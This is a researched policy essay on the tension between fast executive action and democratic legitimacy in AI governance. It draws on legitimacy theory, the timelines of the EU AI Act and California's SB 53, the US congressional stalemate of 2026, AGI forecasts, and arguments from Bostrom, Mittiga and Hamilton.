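# Speed versus Democratic Legitimacy in Urgent AI Governance

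## What do speed and legitimacy mean in AI policy, and why do they conflict?

AI governance is the set of laws, orders, agreements and technical standards through which governments and other institutions control how companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI). A president, minister or agency can make such rules within days on the advice of experts, while a legislature that holds hearings, consults the public and votes often needs years. Acting quickly gives most people no say in the rules, and opponents may later undo them. But by the time a legislature passes a law, developers may have long since replaced the systems it covers. Wars, financial crises and epidemics raise the same conflict, but it is sharper for AI because the technology changes from month to month and some of the harms that governments fear might leave no chance of a second attempt.

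In this debate, speed means how quickly a government's measure takes effect after the government decides to act. The most important deadline is the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at or above expert level. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive.

### Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

Writers on AI policy use "legitimacy" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a normative concept from a descriptive one. In the normative sense, legitimacy is a body's right to make binding rules, as judged by moral and constitutional standards. A government can have or lack that right regardless of whether most people support it.

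Philosophers disagree about where the right to govern comes from. John Locke traced it to the consent of the governed. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified when people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. An expert agency that restricts a dangerous AI model could pass Raz's test without an electoral mandate. On Locke's view, the agency would need the public's consent to decide. Bernard Williams argued that a state must provide security and also justify how it does so, a demand that is particularly relevant in emergencies.

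The descriptive concept of legitimacy goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when people believe in its authority. A clearer name is perceived legitimacy, which means that the people subject to a rule accept its makers' right to impose it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense and argues that technical success cannot produce it. Safety audits and benchmarks measure how well a system performs, but people also ask who had the right to set its rules, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of perceived legitimacy.

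In *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, Scharpf (2007) argues that governments need perceived legitimacy to secure voluntary compliance with decisions that people dislike. Without it, a government has to rely on extensive and very expensive controls and sanctions. When a government shuts off an AI model, as the US government did with two models in June 2026, it imposes a burden on developers and users that they would rather avoid, and their cooperation depends partly on whether they think it had the right to do so.

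### Input, throughput and output

The standard division between input and output legitimacy comes from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who based it on Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by the people and for the people. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes both. Input legitimacy comes from people's say in a decision, which gives them reason to obey because the law expresses their own preferences. Output legitimacy comes from the quality of the results, which gives them reason to obey because government solves problems they could not solve alone. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on what happens between the public's input and the finished policy. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether policy-makers are accountable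 and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open to outside groups.

A European Parliament vote on an international AI convention illustrates input legitimacy. The elected members approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A US executive order of June 2026 on the security of advanced models raises questions of throughput legitimacy. The order gives the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The questions are who took part in the talks that changed the limit, and whether anyone outside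 them could learn why the limit became 30 days.

Government testing of AI models before release draws its legitimacy mainly from its results, which is called output legitimacy. The public did not vote on the testers or their methods. The case for deferring to them is that they find dangers in time, and that case weakens if they miss one.

Scholars often assume that input and output can offset each other, so that good results excuse a lack of participation, or a popular mandate excuses bad results. Schmidt and Wood note that throughput is different, because good procedure cannot make up for poor results or little participation, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both results and participation. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) examined how the use of AI in EU decisions affects citizens' views of input, throughput and output.

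Speed and legitimacy conflict because input and throughput take time. Scharpf made the general point that where preferences diverge, the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution. Majority rule is faster, but it needs courts, rights and other checks to protect minorities, and some of these slow it down. A government in a hurry therefore gives up some input and throughput in the hope of better output, but a fast decision can also be wrong. *The 30-Day problem*, a short essay by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, argues that slow democratic procedure brings out risks that a rushed one overlooks. It cites the European Union's AI Act but does not measure the Act's results.

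Taking longer also doesn't guarantee that more people get a say. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, cites the AI Act negotiations as a case in which civil society groups remained largely shut out.

### Six instruments, from fastest to slowest

Governments have six main instruments for AI policy. The times below are rough, and the ranking by public consent is a judgement of how directly voters or their representatives approve each instrument's content.

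| Instrument | Usual time to make | Who has to agree | Public consent (1 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency directive | Days to weeks | Officials, under powers they already hold | 5 |
| Executive order | Days to months | An elected president | 4 |
| Voluntary accord | Weeks to months | An agency and the companies that sign | 6 |
| Emergency statute | Days to months | The legislature, with debate cut short | 3 |
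| Ordinary statute | A year to several years | The legislature, after hearings and amendments | 1 |
| Treaty | Several years | Governments, then usually their parliaments | 2 |

The rankings by speed and by legitimacy are roughly opposite, with some exceptions. Only the companies that sign a voluntary accord have consented to it. A treaty takes longest but ranks slightly below an ordinary statute in legitimacy, because a parliament can usually only accept or reject the text that diplomats bring home. Emergency statutes vary most in speed, and an alarmed legislature can pass one before lawyers could finish an accord. They differ from emergency powers, which an executive already holds but can use only when someone declares or finds an emergency.

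Recent AI policy shows the timescales involved. A January 2026 Pentagon directive, the subject of Enow's essay, requires the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. President Donald Trump declined to sign one version of the June executive order on 21 May and signed another twelve days later, on 2 June, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Voluntary agreements can also be made and changed quickly. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With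 Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Legislation can take years. Brazil's senators set up a commission in March 2022 to merge three earlier AI bills, the oldest from 2019. By Ter-Minassian's account, the commission worked for 240 days, a later committee took in 85 amendments and extended its deadline several times, and the bill passed one chamber, the Senate, in December 2024, 33 months after the commission was set up.

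The treaty took even longer. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, began negotiating its AI convention in September 2022 and opened it for signature two years later, according to eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Under the Council of Europe's rules, the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states. By October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatures and one ratification, from the European Union, which is not a member state. The convention was therefore still not in force four years after negotiations began.

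An executive can loosen a rule as fast as it can tighten one, so the instruments at the top of the table are not necessarily the strictest. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, his administration revoked a mandatory federal review of powerful AI models that his predecessor, Joe Biden, had created by executive order. The order of June 2026 brought back a similar review in voluntary form, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) traces both changes. Even that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous one. The Pentagon's directive used the fastest instrument of all to speed up the adoption of AI. Anyone who wants executives to have quick powers over AI has to accept that a successor with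 opposite aims will hold them too.

### From haste to reversal

Critics of quick action fear that a hurried government will skip writing down its reasons and hearing objections, because both take time. Even an accurate decision then looks arbitrary, because nobody has explained it. Abiri draws here on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains them clearly and treats those affected with respect. People who had no chance to object have a further grievance. Ter-Minassian cites an experiment by Arras and Braun in which inclusive consultation improved the legitimacy of regulators, which suggests, but does not prove, that exclusion harms it.

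The next link is backlash, meaning organised opposition caused by a measure or by how its makers went about it. Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms performed well in that they gave far more people the means to publish. But the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech, and the firms lost users and faced growing pressure for regulation. However, a government acting under a statute starts with a better claim to authority than these companies had.

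Backlash then has to change what the government does. Scharpf describes how Germany committed itself to destroying 400,000 cows during the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. After violent protests by animal protection groups, it killed only 80,000, and two ministers resigned as voters grew dissatisfied. The beef market had also recovered somewhat by then, so the protests were not the only reason for the change. The case supports the last part of the chain, from protest to non-enforcement, but is weaker evidence that haste caused the backlash. Measures adopted with a single signature are even easier to reverse, because they can be revoked the same way.

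If good results can make up for a lack of public input, a government that acted without consultation and visibly prevented a disaster might win approval afterwards. Preventive AI measures are unlikely to gain support this way, since the public sees little evidence that a disaster was averted.

### From delay to rule by developers

Long deliberation carries a different danger, because companies keep building and releasing models while a legislature debates. Without a law, the developers decide what those models may do, how much testing is enough and when to release them. Ter-Minassian describes a persistent lag between innovation and the rules that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this idea to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed their systems widely.

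In the meantime, developers' decisions work much like public law. Abiri points to the written "constitutions" and guardrails that AI companies give their models, which shape what people around the world can say and find out. Companies can make their procedures fairer, as Meta did by creating an Oversight Board to review its content decisions, but no procedure of their own can give them the public's authorisation. The same applies to technical standards. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) examines the foundation that governs a widely used protocol for connecting AI agents to other software. Anyone can contribute to the protocol, which may raise its input legitimacy, but a cap on top-tier members and restricted seats on the governing board may lower it.

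If this goes on until powerful AI arrives, the most consequential systems will operate under rules their makers wrote. Courts would still provide some oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the prosecution of Robert Morris, whose program crippled much of the early internet in 1988, that when formal rules are missing, oversight falls largely to the courts, which apply existing criminal, contract and tort law. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, which is little help if the damage is irreversible. The report leaves open whether the most extreme warnings about AI are right, but holds that if they are, inaction now would be extremely harmful.

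Delay also creates a legitimacy problem. A legislature that takes four years to pass a law may give it excellent input legitimacy, but during those years people live under rules made by firms they never elected.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to see what harm a technology does before acting makes it harder to change, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and public services depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and adds that AI makes the problem worse because companies keep deploying it in critical infrastructure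 and other high-stakes settings, where the bad effects may show only after serious harm. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) also treats the dilemma as a question of when to act on AI.

Speed and legitimacy conflict because a government that acts early has little evidence, so it can give only weak reasons for its decisions, which invites backlash. If it waits for better evidence, it can justify its decisions more easily, but by then developers have made many of the choices it wanted to govern.

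Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, and favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to do so. One is to keep regulation flexible, so that it can change as understanding improves. The other is to predict early how a technology might develop with and without regulation, and which rules people in the future would find acceptable. Both weaken democratic consent. Flexible rules usually mean that an agency rewrites them without a new vote of the legislature. A government that acts on a prediction has to ask people to accept burdens now because of a harm that nobody has yet seen.

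## Can legislatures finish before powerful AI arrives?

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive range from about a year to several decades from now, and recent laws have taken from eight days to more than six years to make and apply. Whether a legislature can finish in time depends on which forecast is right, what kind of law it wants and when it starts.

### Forecasts of powerful AI

The shortest forecasts tend to come from people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, expected in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One hard test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert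 Einstein completed in 1915.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave an earlier date for a less capable system. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Most people can't do expert-level AI research, so minimal AGI could arrive some time before powerful AI. Both men work for a company that gains when investors expect AGI soon, though they also see models that outsiders don't.

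Researchers as a group have given much later dates. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 of them when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey dates from late 2023 and predates nearly all the systems now in use. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, and because the estimate shifted by 13 years in one year, it is a poor basis for a legislative timetable.

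In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, legislatures have more time than Hassabis's date suggests to deal with harms from wide adoption, such as job losses. Legislatures would gain less time to deal with harms that a single model could cause soon after it is built.

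### The EU AI Act and California's law

The European Union's AI Act is the standard example of a law that took too long. The table lists its main stages, including the dates the EU has since moved.

| Date | Stage | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | The member states' governments agree their position | 20 |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
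| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for both reach a deal | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin to apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can begin to fine those developers | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Rules begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 79 |
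| 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 87 |

The postponements began in July 2025, when more than forty European chief executives asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed later dates for the high-risk rules, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Parliament and the governments agreed to the new dates in 2026, less than a year after the proposal, whereas the original rules had taken more than three years to make.

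However, the EU did not postpone its rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for powerful AI. They already apply, and the Commission can enforce them with fines, so the EU is ahead of both Hassabis's and Legg's dates. It managed this mainly by starting in 2021. The slow process also helped. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but Parliament was still working on its text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it could add some. A faster legislature might have finished the law without them.

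A legislature that finishes before powerful AI arrives may still not be ready for it. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticises the EU AI Act for taking over three years to pass, but also says it may be premature because it could lock the EU into rules that don't fit how AI develops. The Act doesn't cover defence or the concentration of power, and the think tank expects it to be hard to amend.

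California moved faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, a little under a year after it was introduced. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Wiener's first attempt, a stricter bill called SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Counting from the introduction of that bill in February 2024, California took almost 23 months to bring a law into effect.

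### Congress in September 2026

The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but it came under unusual pressure to pass one in September 2026. Current and former researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly warned that AI could kill off humanity within a decade. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to recall members at once and keep them in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that the House had one more week of work scheduled before a break until 9 November. Within days, 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the recess, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026).

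CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes one group of them as conceding that reasonable people might disagree about how to regulate AI, but adding, "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act." Others did disagree. Johnson thought talk of extinction was overstated and said that companies could police themselves, while President Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found neither party united on a plan or, in some cases, even on the need for one.

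Congress did not lack texts. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, by the count in Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. They included:

- a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years;
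- a House bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, which would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns;
- a Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had his own kill-switch bill, which left the companies in control of the switch. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he thought passing a broader AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible".

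For a while the Senate looked closer to agreement. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September, talks between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported Cruz as saying that without a bipartisan agreement, the committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

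That same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to bypass the committee by seeking unanimous consent for his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Cruz blocked it by objecting, since a single objection stops a bill under that procedure (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The bill was short but fairly strict. Under its terms, as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards, and developers of the most advanced models would have to give it access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner's position had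 hardened since July, when his bill required government testing but made incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted it to include a role for "independent judges" and address the patchwork of state laws. He also said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored the bill, replied in effect that the alternative was to trust companies preparing record IPOs to regulate themselves.

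A few streets away, the White House was adopting that alternative. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control:

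1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

No layer gives the government a role, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told the press it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. According to the text, it may later make sense to turn the measures into law. Johnson announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the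 White House, and the accord was signed about two weeks later. Its makers moved that quickly by leaving out everything that would have needed a vote.

### Laws passed in weeks

Congress can pass binding laws almost as fast. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more cautious version, but House leaders replaced it with another text shortly before the vote. The final bill passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Congress set expiry dates for some of the Act's powers.

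The bank rescue of 2008 took 13 days. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion on 20 September. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. Two days later the Senate passed a revised version, which the House passed and President George W. Bush signed on 3 October. The CARES Act, the main US relief law of the COVID-19 pandemic, passed faster and was much larger. Senate Republicans introduced their plan on 19 March 2020. Democrats twice blocked it in procedural votes, partly to get more oversight of a $500 billion fund for businesses. The Senate then passed the amended bill by 96 votes to 0, and Trump signed the roughly $2 trillion package on 27 March.

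The next table applies the pace of each of these laws to an imaginary AI law that a legislature begins on 1 January 2027.

| Model for the pace | Time taken | An AI law begun in January 2027 would arrive in |
|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, from first plan to signature | 8 days | January 2027 |
| Bank rescue, from request to signature | 13 days | January 2027 |
| PATRIOT Act, from the attacks to signature | 45 days | February 2027 |
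| California's SB 53, from introduction to effect | Just under 12 months | December 2027 |
| The same, counting the vetoed SB 1047 | Almost 23 months | November 2028 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | April 2030 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to first fines on general-purpose models | 63 months | April 2032 |

Hassabis's forecast runs from late 2028 to late 2029. A law made at California's pace would arrive before then if it passed on the first attempt, but a veto would delay it into the early part of that period. A law made at the EU's pace would arrive after the period ended. Only the fast laws and a California bill that passes on the first attempt would arrive before Legg's earlier date for minimal AGI. If the researchers' forecast of 2047 is closer to correct, every law in the table would arrive years before powerful AI.

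The fast laws are an imperfect guide because they gave agencies new powers or handed out money. A law on advanced AI has to restrain a rich industry, and someone has to write technical standards before officials can enforce it. The EU's experience suggests that writing the standards alone can take years.

### Where the time goes

People who call democracy too slow for AI usually compare years of law-making with months of technical progress, as the Centre for Future Generations does. They count all of those years as time legislators spent thinking, but the record doesn't support that.

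In the EU, the two chambers took 26 months to settle their positions. Much of that time went to real work on a long, technical bill, but Parliament's committees spent most of 2021 disputing which of them should lead. Negotiations between the chambers took another six months, and late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly derailed them by opposing binding rules for the models behind chatbots. After the deal, legal checks, translation, final votes and publication took almost eight months. The EU could have shortened the 39-month process somewhat without consulting anyone less. In Brazil, too, the expert commission accounted for only about a quarter of the time the AI bill took to pass the Senate, on Ter-Minassian's figures, although later committees also did some deliberating.

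Newsom's veto delayed California's legislation by a year, but some of that time went to deliberation that the legislature had arguably skipped. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, when he rewrote SB 53.

Congress has less excuse for delay. The Senate held nine closed forums on AI in late 2023, and its leaders published a roadmap in May 2024. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation*, published by Senate Democrats, Chuck Schumer described committees as beginning work on specific bills. Two years later, most of those bills had made no progress. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Cruz's objection, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee that day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation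 Act of 2025*, which tracks the bill, lists no later step. Cruz's warning against haste would be more persuasive if the committee, which he chairs, had used that year to debate the bill.

Even bills with broad support can stall. In the same 2024 remarks, Schumer complained that a single senator had blocked the DEFIANCE Act, which lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. The Senate passed it a few weeks later, but the House never voted on it, so the Senate had to pass it again in the next Congress, which it did on 13 January 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as having passed only the Senate, although hardly anyone in those two years had been debating whether victims should be able to sue.

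The effect of lobbying is harder to measure. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many allied groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September demanding binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress not to override strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones, which is close to the trade Cruz wanted. Such pressure probably slows compromise. But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that some of the best-known AI executives were themselves asking for regulation that month, so industry lobbying can't be the whole explanation.

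That leaves disagreement, which looks like the main cause in September 2026. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about state laws and about who should judge a model's safety. Trump opposed new restrictions, and Congress would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Disagreement is normal in a legislature that represents people who disagree. Cruz also had a point about procedure. Unanimous consent would have let the Senate pass a bill that did not yet have a number, with no committee hearing and no recorded vote, so voters could not have seen where each senator stood. Warner was asking for speed at the expense of what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy.

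But if disagreement is the obstacle, cutting deliberation short saves little time. The House members who wanted to cancel the recess were asking for a faster law and more time to debate and amend the existing bills in public. The recess lasted about seven weeks, longer than Congress took to pass the PATRIOT Act.

Congress did bargain in 2008 and 2020, and the bargaining changed both laws. Congress moved quickly because almost everyone thought passing nothing would be worse than passing a flawed bill. In September 2026 the president and the Speaker were content with no law, so delay suited them. A serious AI disaster might change that overnight. Schatz told reporters that if a "catastrophic event" happened before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to "deal with it", and that otherwise Congress should take up the issue after the vote. After such an event, Congress would probably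 act within weeks, but it would be responding to a disaster that the law was supposed to prevent.

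## What are the best arguments for acting first and for deliberating first?

A legislature that waits for a disaster before it acts can still do some good if people can recover and learn from what went wrong. The case for letting an executive act first is strongest where they can't. It runs:

1. Advanced AI may soon make it possible to cause harms that nobody can undo.
2. Protecting people from such harms comes before a government's other duties, because the other duties depend on it.
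3. A legislature may not act in time, and an executive can.
4. So the executive should act first and public deliberation should follow.

The case for deliberating first runs:

1. Rules on AI bind everyone, and people disagree deeply about what the rules should be.
2. People who disagree have a right to an equal say in the rules that bind them.
3. Wide discussion catches mistakes that a few officials would miss.
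4. How much risk to accept is a question of values, which experts can't settle for everyone else.
5. So a government should hold the discussion before it imposes the rules.

Few people hold either view without qualification, and some of the best-known defenders of each accept parts of the other.

### Harms that cannot be undone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument from irreversible harm in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw one, and points out that people can't un-invent things.

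Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Before long any bright science student could have worked out how to destroy a city, and a few people would have done it.

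Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

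The risk from a weapon of this kind depends heavily on how many people can build it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would use one. If only 1,000 specialists can build it, there is about a one in 10,000 chance that any of them would use it. If 100 million people can build it, about ten of them would. An AI model that gives ordinary users a specialist's skills could raise the number of capable people that far without any new discovery in biology or physics. Once a developer releases such a model for public download, no government can recall the copies.

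Bostrom concludes that general protection against black balls would require real-time surveillance everywhere in the world, and that in some scenarios governments would need to have it running before a black ball is invented. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

This argument supports haste less than it seems to. Bostrom advises using times of relative peace to build stronger ways of resolving international disputes, and a government that starts early enough can consult people as it prepares. His story also gives little support for quick bans. He imagines President Franklin Roosevelt banning nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, and the ban fails because excluded scientists guess the secret, employees leak it and researchers abroad discover it. Worldwide surveillance might also be impossible to undo. Irreversibility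 is a good reason to hold back one AI model for 30 days, since the developer can still release it afterwards, but a much weaker reason to create powers that nobody could later take away.

### Security before other political goods

Thomas Hobbes, writing after the English Civil War, held that people should accept any power able to end the "war of all against all". He conceded that unchecked rulers might persecute the innocent, but thought having no ruler was much worse. Bernard Williams agreed that how to secure order and safety is the "first" question of politics, because a state has to answer it before it can answer others. But he thought security was usually not enough to make a state legitimate. A legitimate state must also use its power in ways its people can accept, and what they accept changes with their circumstances.

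Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, turned this into a theory of emergencies. The article appeared in the *American Political Science Review*. It divides legitimacy into two levels:

- Foundational legitimacy requires a government to meet its citizens' essential safety needs.
- Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power acceptably, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights.

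In normal times a government can keep people safe while holding elections and respecting rights. In an emergency, elections or rights may stand in the way of urgent action, and Mittiga argues that safety then takes priority because people must survive before they can live well. One of his examples is Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

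On Mittiga's account, foundational legitimacy also depends on whether a state could respond to coming threats, so even a peaceful and prosperous state lacks it if it plausibly could not. If he is right, a government that can't stop the release of a catastrophic AI model has a legitimacy problem even before anyone builds such a model.

Mittiga thinks that, to prevent climate catastrophe, governments might justifiably restrict meat-eating, censor climate denial, bar some candidates from office and overturn referendums against carbon taxes. He offers this as a warning, and says that governments should prevent emergencies so that they never need such measures. He also suggests that any authoritarian measure should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of working and go no further than the crisis requires.

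Critics have mostly attacked the idea that less democracy would help. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* keeps Mittiga's terms but argues that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), in the *Journal of Democracy*, notes that pro-carbon interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike. According to *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes*, how hard autocracies try also varies with the combination of fossil fuel wealth and limits on the executive. Mittiga sets aside the comparison between democracies and autocracies as an empirical question, but his own condition that a measure must have a reasonable chance of working makes it relevant. For AI, the worry is that companies can lobby a president at least as easily as a legislature. The White House accord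 of September 2026 has no penalties.

Safety comes first when a society's survival or basic order is at stake, but it doesn't follow that any gain in safety outweighs any loss of democracy. People need food before they can vote, for example, but a slightly better harvest wouldn't justify cancelling an election. Mittiga avoids this mistake by limiting his claim to serious and credible threats. But in September 2026 Americans were arguing about whether AI posed such a threat, and a government that invokes the priority of safety has to assume that it does.

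### Energy in the executive

The classic case for giving urgent decisions to one person is Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), written to defend the proposed US Constitution. Hamilton called energy in the executive essential to protection against foreign attack and to the steady administration of the laws. He thought one person would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than any group. He also argued that one person is easier to hold accountable, because when several people share a decision, each can blame the others and the public finds it harder to know whom to punish.

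In the same essay, Hamilton wrote that quick decisions in a legislature are more often harmful than useful, because disagreement there encourages careful thought and restrains the majority. He wanted laws to be made slowly and carried out quickly, so his essay is weak support for a president who makes new rules on AI because Congress hasn't.

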